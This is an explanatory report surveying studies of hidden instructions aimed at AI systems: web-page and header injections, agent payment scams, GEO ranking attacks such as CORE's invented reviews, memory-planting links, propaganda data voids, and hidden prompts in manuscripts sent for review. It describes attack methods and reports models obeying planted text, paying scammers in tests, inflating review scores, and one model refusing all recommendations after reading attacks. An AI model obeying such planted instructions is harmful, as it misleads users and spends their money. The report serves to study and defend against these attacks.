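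Khodayari and colleagues classify disruptive instructions as offensive, but many of them look like another form of protection. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 have a disruptive instruction and 1,795 have a protective one, so at least 1,617 have both. Only 653 hosts have more than one instruction, so on at least 964 hosts a single instruction received both labels. The widely copied template may account for many of these. Still, an owner who tells a scraper to return random numbers is usually trying to disrupt uninvited scraping.

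Website owners may hide instructions to AI systems in their pages because AI agents don't consistently respect robots.txt, a file owners have used for decades to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of a site. A hidden instruction is no more enforceable, but it may spoil the output of a program that ignores the file.

Some of these instructions are meant to help. Google found sites that asked AI summarisers to add context for the reader's benefit. Unit 42's article on the attacks opens with a notice asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. That notice is also an embedded instruction by the usual definition, so a filter that deleted all such text would delete it too.

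Reputation manipulation, which includes product promotion and 48 attempts to boost a job candidate, makes up about a tenth of the total. Only 13 attempts sought to steal data. Nine of them asked for the model's hidden setup instructions, and four asked for secrets such as access keys. The threat could still be serious despite the low number, because a thief has more reason than an annoyed blogger to disguise the wording or show it only to the intended victim.

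### Where the instructions sit

About 70% of the instructions are in parts of a page that browsers never display. These include 7,887 in headers, 1,996 in structured data, 675 in developers' comments and 221 in page metadata. Most of the headers have invented names, and the X-AI header alone contains 6,535 instructions.

The other 4,608 instructions are in ordinary page elements, which a browser would normally show. The researchers opened those pages in an automated browser in January 2026 and found that 2,703 of the instructions were hidden and 236 were visible. Nearly all of the rest were gone. Common ways of hiding the instructions included using tiny type, matching the text colour to the background, and placing another element on top.

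Their definition of "out of sight" is broad, however. It covers any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5, the usual accessibility minimum, although many people can read pale grey text that fails this test. It also covers text outside the visible area of the window, some of which a reader may reach by scrolling. The 70% figure doesn't depend on these judgements.

Unit 42 reports a very different pattern: 37.8% of the instructions it detected were in plain view. The group doesn't publish its sample size. Its list of hiding places also leaves out headers, where Khodayari and colleagues found half of their instructions, so the two sets of percentages cover different locations.

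Many instructions stay online for a long time. Among the Common Crawl pages that also had older copies in the Internet Archive, 93% already contained an instruction three months earlier, and 66% a year earlier. These figures leave out pages whose owners had removed an instruction before October 2025. But by the January visit, roughly three months later, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements had disappeared, some probably because a job listing had closed.

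### What page format changes

In the summarisation trials described earlier, the 13 models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

| Models | Followed the instruction | Pointed it out |
|---|---|---|
| Three small models | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Five medium models | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Three large models | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Two closed models | 0.6% | 25.1% |

The small models have up to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The closed models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, whose makers keep their sizes private.

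The study's headline figure of 8% applies only to the small models reading plain text. The overall rate was 3.9% on plain text and at most 1.1% in any other format. The relative difference was larger for the ten models outside the small group, which followed about 27 instructions in 1,000 plain-text runs and about four in 3,000 runs with the other formats, as calculated from the reported rates.

Khodayari and colleagues' explanation is that markup shows a model which sentences are hidden, but others are possible. Even when a long HTML page or raw response fits within a model's input limit, one sentence may have less influence among thousands of lines of code. The structured snapshot was much shorter, but it comes from the page as the browser renders it, so some of the instructions probably never reached the model.

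Extracting plain text also discards headers and most metadata, so any of the 100 instructions placed there could not have worked in the plain-text runs. Plain text still had the highest success rate, which makes the paper's explanation more convincing for HTML and raw responses. A cleaner experiment would test the same sentence in the same HTML page twice, once visible and once hidden, and change nothing else.

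If this is right, developers face a trade-off. Short, clean text takes less compute to process and avoids overloading small models, but it removes evidence that somebody hid a sentence. Cloudflare's Markdown conversion also discards styling, though these trials did not test Markdown.

The low success rates also reflect how crude most of the instructions were. An attacker targeting a specific agent would test and refine the wording. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 tests of a browsing agent, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's safeguards and 11.2% with them. Those attacks targeted an agent that could act, while the summarisation trials tested only whether a planted sentence changed what a model wrote.

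### Later scans

Google repeated its search on several versions of the Common Crawl archive to look for change over time. The number of instructions it classed as malicious rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Most of what it found was pranks, guidance, self-promotion or attempts to turn AI systems away. Even the malicious examples mostly came from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting.

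Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells protection for AI agents and could benefit from alarming results, but she found few injection attempts. She examined the headers of 217 million page responses from September 2026. In the sample, 7,959 sites sent a header meant for AI systems, and 7,271 of those sent pointers to other material. Most pointed to an llms.txt file, a proposed standard way for a site to give AI systems information about itself. Andrews classified the headers from only 30 sites as injection attempts, and 22 of those sites were sending pranks.

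Andrews counted sites, in a sample with less than a fifth as many pages as the earlier study. In that study, Khodayari and colleagues counted every copy of an instruction and added servers from two specialised search engines. Andrews's lower count therefore does not show a sharp fall from the thousands of header instructions they found. Both scans are consistent with a small number of operators sending the same line with every page.

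Scans can easily overcount. In Andrews' data, matching header names against AI-related keywords would have wrongly flagged 910 sites. A header also does no harm unless the agent's software passes it to the model, which many tools never do. In her small tests, three Claude models noticed the planted headers and by default did not act on them. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they did so in seven of nine runs. Nine runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the result makes sense because the user had in effect given the website permission to instruct the models.

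Few llms.txt files appear to contain injections. A second scan by Andrews' company found two injection attempts among 113,457 sites. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 of the files and mentions only "a few" with injections.

### Attempted payments and missing losses

Security companies have published more dramatic cases, and they tend to describe attempts in words that suggest harm. Unit 42 writes that attackers have "actively weaponized" the technique and lists 12 examples from live pages. One page has a hidden instruction for the agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another has one, in a comment, to delete its database. Unit 42 rates the second as critical, but it bases its ratings on the action requested, because it can rarely see whether an instruction worked. It knows of no confirmed case in which the military-glasses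 page, or anything like it, got past a working AI advert reviewer.

The effect of a successful command depends on what the AI reading it can do. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* that a browser AI "that can only summarize is low-risk". A request for $5,000, for example, matters only if the agent can make payments.

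*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes a scam aimed at AI agents that can make payments. The scam site poses as documentation for a Python library. Its operators stuffed the page with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help would find it. They also used hidden text and structured data to tell the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence, and to supply a card-payment link and a cryptocurrency address. A buyer who pays in cryptocurrency receives a fake access key.

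Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools, gave it no spending limit, and ran it on 26 language models in a closed test environment. Four of the models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company calls this "measurable real-world impact", but the test used no real money.

The test also can't show that the hidden text was responsible. The scam combines a command with fabricated evidence, and the visible page shows human programmers the same false demand for payment. An agent that believed the visible page might have paid anyway. Zscaler doesn't report a run with the hidden text removed.

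A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site. When Zscaler supplied the real DeBank site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Few accepted it even without that comparison. GPT-5.4 did so when given other sources that lacked the real address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given only the fake page.

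Zscaler found payments to the first scam's cryptocurrency address, but they were larger than the sum the site asked for, and the company thinks they may come from earlier frauds. Zscaler also linked the operators to ten similar sites. One of these, a running-shoe page, was already among Unit 42's 12 cases in March, so adding the two companies' findings would count it twice.

Later accounts can report an attempted attack as one that caused losses. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with entries written partly by AI. Its entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) attributes "financial losses" to the two campaigns Zscaler reported and classes the harm as "realized, not just potential". Zscaler's report documents no such loss. The AI that helped write the entry seems to have made this mistake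 without anyone trying to mislead it.

None of these scans and company reports identifies anyone who lost money because an agent obeyed a web page, but they would probably miss small losses. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, suggests in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that the scammers ask for a few dollars to avoid triggering fraud alerts or exceeding agents' spending limits. The owner of a coding agent could easily mistake a $3 charge for a genuine software licence fee.

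## Pages written to be recommended or cited by AI search

Sellers, publishers and governments often want AI search products to find their pages, cite them and repeat their content. Writing or editing pages for this purpose is called generative engine optimization (GEO), and much of it uses only ordinary visible text. By contrast, most of the web-page instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found seem meant to drive AI systems away.

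### From the question to the answer

When someone asks an assistant to recommend a fast, quiet kettle, the model either searches the web or answers from its training. If it searches, an index returns candidate pages, and a ranking program puts them in order. The model receives the first few, either whole or as short extracts, and writes an answer with links.

The seller of the Ostrell has little control over whether the model searches. After that, the page's titles, keywords and incoming links affect whether the index returns it, and its wording affects how high it ranks and whether the model uses it. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, writes the chance of a citation as a product:

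*P*(cited) = *P*(search happens) × *P*(page retrieved, given a search) × *P*(page cited, given retrieval)

In one audit that the survey covers, ChatGPT did not search in 57.8% of runs. If the index returns the Ostrell page in 10% of the remaining runs and the model cites it in half of those, the page appears in about 2.1% of answers. A rewrite that raises the citation rate to 60% but lowers retrieval to 8% reduces the total to 2.0%. Most GEO experiments hand the page straight to the model, so they would record the same rewrite as a 20% improvement.

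### Quotations and coffee machines

Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term GEO in a paper first released in November 2023. According to Martinez, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries and rewrote one of the five in nine ways. They measured the share of the answer's words that the model credited to that page, giving more weight to words near the start. Adding quotations raised the average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old search-engine trick, lowered it to 17.7%.

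The rise to 27.2% is a relative gain of 41%, which marketers often repeat as a promise that GEO increases visibility by "up to 40%". But the study did not measure clicks or whether a search would have found the page, and it did little to ensure that the added statistics were true. The five shares always sum to 100%, so a page can gain share only if other pages lose it. When the edit added references, the fifth-ranked page's share rose by 115% and the first-ranked page's fell by 30%.

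In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave Llama-2 a list of ten invented coffee machines and a request for an affordable one. They then used the model's gradients to search for a string of characters that, when added to one product's listing, would make the model begin its answer with that product. The search resembles the one that produced trigger phrases for film reviews, and the resulting string is just as nonsensical.

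The target was a $199 machine that the model almost never recommended. After 100 rounds of the search, it became the top recommendation, and the model described it as relatively inexpensive. The effect depended heavily on the order of the product list. When the researchers shuffled the list, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of 200 runs. Shuffling the list during the search too produced a more reliable string.

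### Attacks on live search products

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested products in public use, including Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Their preference manipulation attacks are texts that push a model to favour one product or avoid its rivals. They put up 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news outlets, added commands to some of the pages, and asked the AI products for recommendations.

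An attack raised the rate at which Bing Copilot recommended invented cameras from 34.0% to 59.4% when they competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. The rate for the real cameras stayed at 57.9%, because one answer can recommend several products. When the competitor was another invented camera, which Bing had always recommended before the attack, Bing recommended that competitor less often.

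These requests directed the assistant to the researchers' own website because an ordinary search would not have found the pages. To check whether this instruction mattered, the researchers added a line to their laboratory's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, claiming that it was the only reliable source about the lab. They then asked about the lab without mentioning GitHub. Three models running in Perplexity repeated the claim in all 23 runs in which they had read the page. The topic was an easy one, however, because few other pages discuss the lab.

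An attack can be on a different page from the one it promotes. A command on one site to promote an invented newspaper on another worked at most 25% of the time in Bing, but in 80% of those successes the answer never mentioned the page with the command. The newspaper's owner could plausibly deny involvement. Some attacks worked without a command. When models had to choose between news plugins (add-on tools) from their descriptions, calling one of them the best had little effect, but accusing its rivals of serious crimes worked.

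The researchers told the companies about these attacks in March 2024, and Microsoft added protections, so the success rates were measured on products that have since changed.

### When every seller attacks

The same team had four invented books compete and varied how many of their pages contained an attack. They concluded that each seller has a reason to attack whatever the others do, but that when they all attack, they all get fewer recommendations than if nobody had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, illustrated below with invented figures for two kettle sellers. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that recommend the Ostrell, then the percentage that recommend its rival.

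| | Rival does not attack | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ostrell's seller does not attack** | 60, 60 | 20, 80 |
| **Ostrell's seller attacks** | 80, 20 | 40, 40 |

Attacking raises the Ostrell's rate from 60% to 80% if the rival does not attack, and from 20% to 40% if it does. The rival faces the same choice, so both attack and each ends up with 40% instead of 60%. The rows don't have to sum to 100 because an answer can recommend both kettles or neither.

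Sellers who compete month after month might do better. Suppose each stays honest until the other attacks, and then attacks forever. Breaking the truce gains 20 points now and costs 20 points in every later month. If a recommendation next month is worth *δ* times as much as one today, honesty pays when

20*δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*) ≥ 20

which means *δ* must be at least one-half. But the truce only works if each seller notices the other's attack, and a hidden line on a web page is easy to miss.

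The experimental results only partly match the theory. In the charts by Nestaas and colleagues, each additional attacker is labeled with a number that appears to be the change in that seller's own recommendation rate. Across the four systems tested, the second seller to attack gained between 17 and 32 percentage points, while the fourth lost between 5 and 99. The largest loss was with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which often refused to recommend anything after reading several attacks. If this reading of the charts is right, the last honest seller would do better not to attack, and the paper overstates how consistently attacking benefits the seller.

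### Honest rewriting and invented reviews

Two newer test collections cover shopping. Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, adapted 13,746 requests from a Reddit forum about durable products and matched each with ten Amazon listings. In 2,000 test cases, a language model rewrote one of the ten listings without seeing the shopper's request. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked the ten products before and after the change. The researchers counted how many places the rewritten product moved up, and their averages across the five rankers give these results:

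| How the listing was rewritten | Average places gained |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 or Claude, one-sentence request | +0.56 or +0.57 |
| GPT-4.1, one-sentence request | −0.03 |
| GPT-4.1, best of 15 fixed recipes | +0.14 |
| GPT-4.1, recipe for advertising style | −1.82 |
| GPT-4.1, best automatically improved recipe | +0.29 |

Only four of the fifteen recipes did better than asking GPT-4.1 for a description that would rank higher. An authoritative tone, which is common GEO advice, lowered descriptions by 1.4 places when GPT-5 was the ranker. The researchers then had a program revise the recipes repeatedly, using the rankings as feedback, which improved 63 of the 75 combinations of recipe and ranker. The revised recipes all came to favour facts that are easy to scan and match what buyers are likely to ask.

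The biggest improvements came from repairing recipes that had done badly, such as one that turned the listing into a short story. Bagga and colleagues treat the improvements as a success for systematic optimisation, but even the best revised recipe gained about half as much as a one-sentence request to a stronger model, so a seller could reasonably skip the optimisation and use the stronger model.

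*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a method that had far larger effects. Its test collection, ProductBench, covers 15 categories with 200 products in each. For every product, the researchers collected ten results from Amazon's search and tried to promote the last one. CORE uses a language model to draft an argument for ranking the target first, then adds the argument to the product's listing. It submits the list to the model under attack, compares the resulting order with the desired one, and revises the argument until the two orders are close enough. In another version, the argument is written as a customer review.

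Without the added text, the target never reached the top five. The best version of the text for each model put it in the top five 91.4% of the time, the top three 86.6% of the time, and first place 80.3% of the time, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3. The invented reviews also read almost as naturally as ordinary text, as measured by a program that scores how predictable a passage is.

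The difference between half a place and a jump from last to first probably has several causes. CORE has access to the other products, can try again after each ranking, and can invent a customer. The E-GEO rewriter is given neither the request nor the competing products, and is instructed to keep to the facts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humanity's Last Choice* that scores from different GEO tests can reflect how much each test lets the writer change, as well as how good the method is.

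### Whether the gains survive a real search

Martinez points out that CORE gives the ranker a fixed list of ten products and always puts its target last. It therefore measures how well text can reorder products after retrieval. E-GEO has the same limitation, which matters because a rewrite can help at one step and hurt at another. In SAGEO Arena, a test with 171,003 documents and its own retrieval step, optimising only the main text of a page reduced its presence in the top 20 results by about 9% and its final citations by 6%.

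Common methods for writing these pages also do poorly outside the tests that made them popular. C-SEO Bench tested 54 combinations of writing method and subject area, and only three produced a significant improvement. Chance alone could account for one or two of those if the study didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The gains shrank as more competing pages used the same methods.

There is even less evidence about customers. After the owner of one website in the survey optimised some pages, visits to them from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold, but visits to the other pages grew 3.5-fold because more people were using ChatGPT. Adjusted for that growth, the estimated effect of the edits was a 1.82-fold increase in visits. Repeating the analysis with made-up dates for the edits gave a *p*-value of 0.16, so an effect that large could easily be a coincidence.

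Martinez concludes that editing a page after the search has found it can change how a model uses it, but that none of the 45 studies shows a lasting effect on discovery or sales across products. This conclusion fits the numbers well. A GEO agency that promises more customers is therefore claiming much more than the research shows, though it may have private results that support the claim.

### Where editing becomes manipulation

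Sellers have a reasonable case for GEO. A page that never mentions noise will lose out when a buyer asks for a quiet kettle, however quiet the kettle is. Search engines themselves advise sellers to write descriptive pages. Jin and colleagues add that models largely keep the order of the search results, which leaves small businesses far down the list. A study of 112 start-ups in Martinez's survey gives this some support. ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of their products by name but mentioned them in only 3.3% of general requests for products of that kind. But the argument is a weak defence of CORE, because large companies can use the same method.

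A user who asks for an affordable coffee machine and is told to buy the $199 one gets worse advice, and usually can't see why. An edit helps that user if it gives the model a true and relevant fact that it would otherwise have missed. An edit that only makes the same facts more appealing to the model raises the product's ranking without helping the buyer.

Martinez proposes four tests for an edited page. It should keep the original facts and qualifications, give verifiable evidence, inform the reader without giving the model hidden commands, and both disclose its commercial purpose and treat competitors fairly. Moving the Ostrell's three-minute boiling time to the top of the page passes all four. Inventing a laboratory test or a satisfied customer fails the second because the evidence can't be verified.

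But an edit can pass all four tests and still leave the page misleading. If the original Ostrell page never mentioned that the lid seal wears out, a faithful rewrite won't mention it either. Matching the user's wording is another hard case. Nestaas and colleagues note that a shop claiming to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" is likely to be recommended to someone who asks for that, even if the claim is false. But ordinary search advice also recommends using the words people search for.

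Bagga and colleagues are more hopeful that models can separate the two. They told their rankers to flag and demote misleading listings, then had a program revise some manipulative recipes to rank well without being flagged. One recipe originally used extravagant superlatives. Every ranker flagged all of its listings, and GPT-5 moved them down by an average of 4.14 places. After the revisions, the recipe used more careful, factual prose. The rankers flagged fewer than 8% of its listings, and GPT-5 moved its listings up by an average of 0.52 places.

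The researchers conclude that under this defence, rank gains come from better content. The experiment suggests that blatant manipulation can backfire, but it can't show that the surviving claims are true. A ranker that sees only the listing can't check them, so a false claim stated calmly might rank as well as a true one.

### Links that try to change an assistant's memory

A page normally has to be selected in each new search to influence the answer, but some links are designed to have a longer-lasting effect. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant preferences in people's assistants. Many assistants accept links that contain a prewritten message. Clicking the button opens the assistant with a request to summarise the page and then remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that preference, it can affect answers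 to unrelated questions weeks later.

The technique gets around the usual distinction between a user's request and outside text, because the command arrives in the user's own message. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still follow it. The user may never have read the message, which is hidden in a long web address until they click.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such messages from 31 companies in links in email traffic. All the companies were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free software helps website owners add the buttons, and its promoters call it a "growth hack". Some messages were meant to store whole passages of advertising copy, in addition to gaining trust.

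Microsoft gives hypothetical examples of harm, such as a business owner who loses the company's savings on cryptocurrency, but doesn't report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the preference. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. The practice is clearly real, but its effect on purchases is unknown. People who suspect they clicked such a link can usually view their assistant's saved memories and delete the entry.

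### The Pravda network

Political writers can exploit the same weaknesses in AI search as sellers. The best-known case is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the sites mostly republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, and the sites published more than 3.6 million articles that year.

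Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) wrote *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They argue that the network's sites are aimed at AI systems more than at people. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

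Evidence of intent is stronger for a separate operation. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions. The documents describe sites that imitate Wikipedia and a plan for about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany, all meant to influence search engines and chatbots. At least three of the imitation sites went online before their hosting company blocked them. A plan to influence chatbots doesn't show that they were influenced, so researchers have to test what chatbots say.

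NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims that the Pravda network had spread. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 33.5% of the answers repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive. Daly's *Researchers Reveal How Russia's Propaganda Network "Infects" Leading AI Chatbots* adds that 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda stories. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 of those didn't link to the network. Some models may have learned the claims in training or found them elsewhere, and the audit can't show that Pravda was responsible.

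Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked four chatbots 13 questions in April 2025, repeating them in Britain and Switzerland to collect 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), which is closer to NewsGuard's result, but only four of those answers used the link to support the false claim.

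The researchers blame data voids, which are topics with few reliable sources. Five of their questions came from NewsGuard's report, five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and three concerned claims that major news outlets had already debunked. All 34 links to Pravda appeared in answers to the first ten questions. They argue that if the network had corrupted the models broadly, the links should have appeared for all kinds of questions.

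This is good evidence against broad corruption, but it doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation. A network that publishes millions of articles on obscure subjects will have the most influence where nobody else has written anything, and it may have invented the subject. Lawfare and Ridl both make similar points, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose.

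### How the questions determine the rate

An audit's overall rate is an average over the questions it asks:

overall rate = *w* × (rate on obscure questions) + (1 − *w*) × (rate on familiar questions)

where *w* is the share of obscure questions. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 40% of answers to obscure questions and 2% of answers to familiar ones. An audit with only obscure questions would report 40%, and one in which they make up a tenth would report 5.8%, although the chatbot is the same.

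Choice of topic can't explain the whole gap between the two 2025 audits. Even if all 21 supportive answers came from the five NewsGuard questions, that would be 21 out of 160, or 13%, well below NewsGuard's 33%. The phrasing of the prompts may explain some of the rest. In NewsGuard's 2024 audit, described by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, testers asked about each claim neutrally, then with a question that assumed it was true, and then with a request to write disinformation. A chatbot that corrects a claim when asked neutrally may still comply with the last request. The two audits also tested different sets of chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting debunked claims as repeated ones, but that seems inconsistent with NewsGuard's separate figure of 48.2% for debunking.

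The 2026 audits differ even more. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda group under European Union sanctions. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52% refuted them. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately asked about topics with little or no mainstream coverage, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims about 70% of the time.

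| Audit | Questions about | Answers | Repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims spread by Pravda | 450 | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Ten obscure claims, three familiar ones | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned group | 3,000 | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics lacking mainstream coverage | 128 per model | 70% and 71% |

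Two months after GDI's report, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) described a much larger automated audit. Leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda far less often than earlier work had suggested, and less often still when asked general questions about Ukraine. When they presented the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time.

Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. But a small audit is as likely to understate the problem as to overstate it, unless its questions are skewed. Selective questions better explain the overstatement, and they also explain how GDI could report 70% in the same season. GDI's figure describes what two models do when reliable coverage is missing, so it is a useful warning for someone researching an obscure accusation but a poor estimate of what most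 people see.

To estimate that, researchers would need to know how often people ask about such topics, and AI companies hold most of that information. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies should publish aggregated data on what users ask. Some developers are acting without that data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a new language model, cites NewsGuard's one-third figure as one reason for excluding the Pravda sites from the model's training data.

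## Manuscripts, job applications and court filings that address an AI assessor

A manuscript, job application or court filing goes to an assessor who has to decide about that one document, whereas a web page written for AI search competes for a place in an answer. A writer who suspects that the assessor uses AI can try to sway that AI through the document. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden messages to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a public archive where scientists often post manuscripts before peer review.

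### Requests hidden in 18 manuscripts

Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the archive for likely wording and found 18 papers with hidden requests for favourable reviews. The requests were in white or microscopic type, which a person reading the PDF would miss.

Ten papers included instructions to write a positive review, in some cases without mentioning weaknesses. Three included instructions to recommend acceptance, and two included both. The other three included an outline for the review, with four strengths to praise and a few trivial faults to mention. The wording within each type was almost identical, which suggests to Lin that authors copied it from one another. The true number of such papers is probably higher, because authors could hide the text in the version they send to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

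One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the text as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Of the 100 leading medical journals in a study Lin cites, 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. Reviewers use it anyway. By one estimate, AI substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the sentences in reviews for AI conferences after ChatGPT's release.

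Lin replies that a real trap would contain a neutral or absurd instruction, such as a request to review a different paper, whereas all 18 requests helped the author. The requests would also have made poor traps because a favourable review written by a chatbot on request looks much like any other favourable review. The three outlines might have left recognisable wording, but the author would then have had to complain about a favourable review.

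### Why the experiments disagree

*Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the simple requests on two papers rejected by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. GPT-4o reviewed each paper five times without the request and five times with it hidden in the PDF, giving a rating from 1 to 10 each time. With the request, the average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. The model still listed weaknesses, despite the hidden instruction not to.

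Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found much larger effects. Keuper gave ten models 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, told them that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of papers, and asked for a rating on its official form. The planted text either praised the paper and asked for high scores or did the opposite. These are the shares of ratings at "borderline accept" or better for six of the models:

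| Model | Nothing planted | Praise planted | Criticism planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline scores. GPT-4o already rated the rejected papers at 8 or more, so a request for praise could not raise their scores much. By Keuper's measure, those papers would almost certainly have counted as acceptances with or without the request. Mistral Medium shows the same problem, since planted praise moved its result by one percentage point and planted criticism by 99. A small rise therefore doesn't show that a model is unaffected by such text. The rise was larger where the starting score was lower. *Are We There Yet?* (2024), which Lin cites, reported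 that injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

The baselines can't explain why GPT-4o went on listing weaknesses, but the position of the request may be part of the reason. Keuper put the planted sentence at the start of the user's message, ahead of the paper, where a model could easily take it for the reviewer's own request. The request that Collu and colleagues copied came from the end of a manuscript. They then wrote stronger versions, with tags meant to catch the model's attention, and these generally worked on 26 rejected papers. In Lin's own test, hidden requests made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

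The models that seemed to resist in Keuper's experiment are weak evidence of resistance. Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen3 gave ratings that don't exist on the form, most often a 4, between 56% and 70% of the time. A 4 doesn't count as an acceptance, which helps explain their low acceptance rates. A model that can't follow the reviewer's instructions may also simply be bad at following an author's.

Hidden text also has to reach the model. When Keuper uploaded test PDFs, ChatGPT received white and tiny text, while Google's Gemini service did not, apparently because it read an image of the page. Collu and colleagues did mislead Gemini 2.5 Flash, so whether hidden text gets through may depend on the interface or how it is hidden.

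When a reviewer pastes a paper into a chatbot, the model's leniency may distort the review more than planted text would. In Keuper's sample, 43% of the scores from human reviewers were "borderline accept" or better. With nothing planted in the papers, six of the ten models gave such scores at least 85% of the time.

### Markers that expose AI-written reviews

Conference organisers have used the same technique on reviewers. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered two policies for 2026. One banned any use of language models in reviewing, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. The conference applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

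In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues checked for violations by hiding instructions in the papers' PDFs. They compiled 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and told any language model reading the PDF to include both in its review. They then searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match.

ICML's organisers found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, that broke the ban on using AI, written by 506 people who had agreed to it. They removed those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because an author who was reviewing in return for having the paper considered had broken the ban. The share of reviews under the ban that broke it would be a more useful figure, but the organisers didn't publish it. It must be higher than 1%, because the total also includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI.

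The organisers say that the chance of picking any particular pair of phrases is below one in ten billion. That is different from the chance of accusing an innocent reviewer, which depends on how many of the phrases people use anyway. If a human-written review happens to contain *k* of the 170,000 phrases, the chance that it contains both of the paper's phrases is about

(*k* ÷ 170,000)²

With *k* at 100, the chance of a false match is one in 2.9 million per review. Across roughly 80,000 reviews, the chance of at least one false match would be about 3%, before any manual check. Agarwal and colleagues say only that false positives are "strongly controlled", without giving a figure, but the arithmetic supports their claim.

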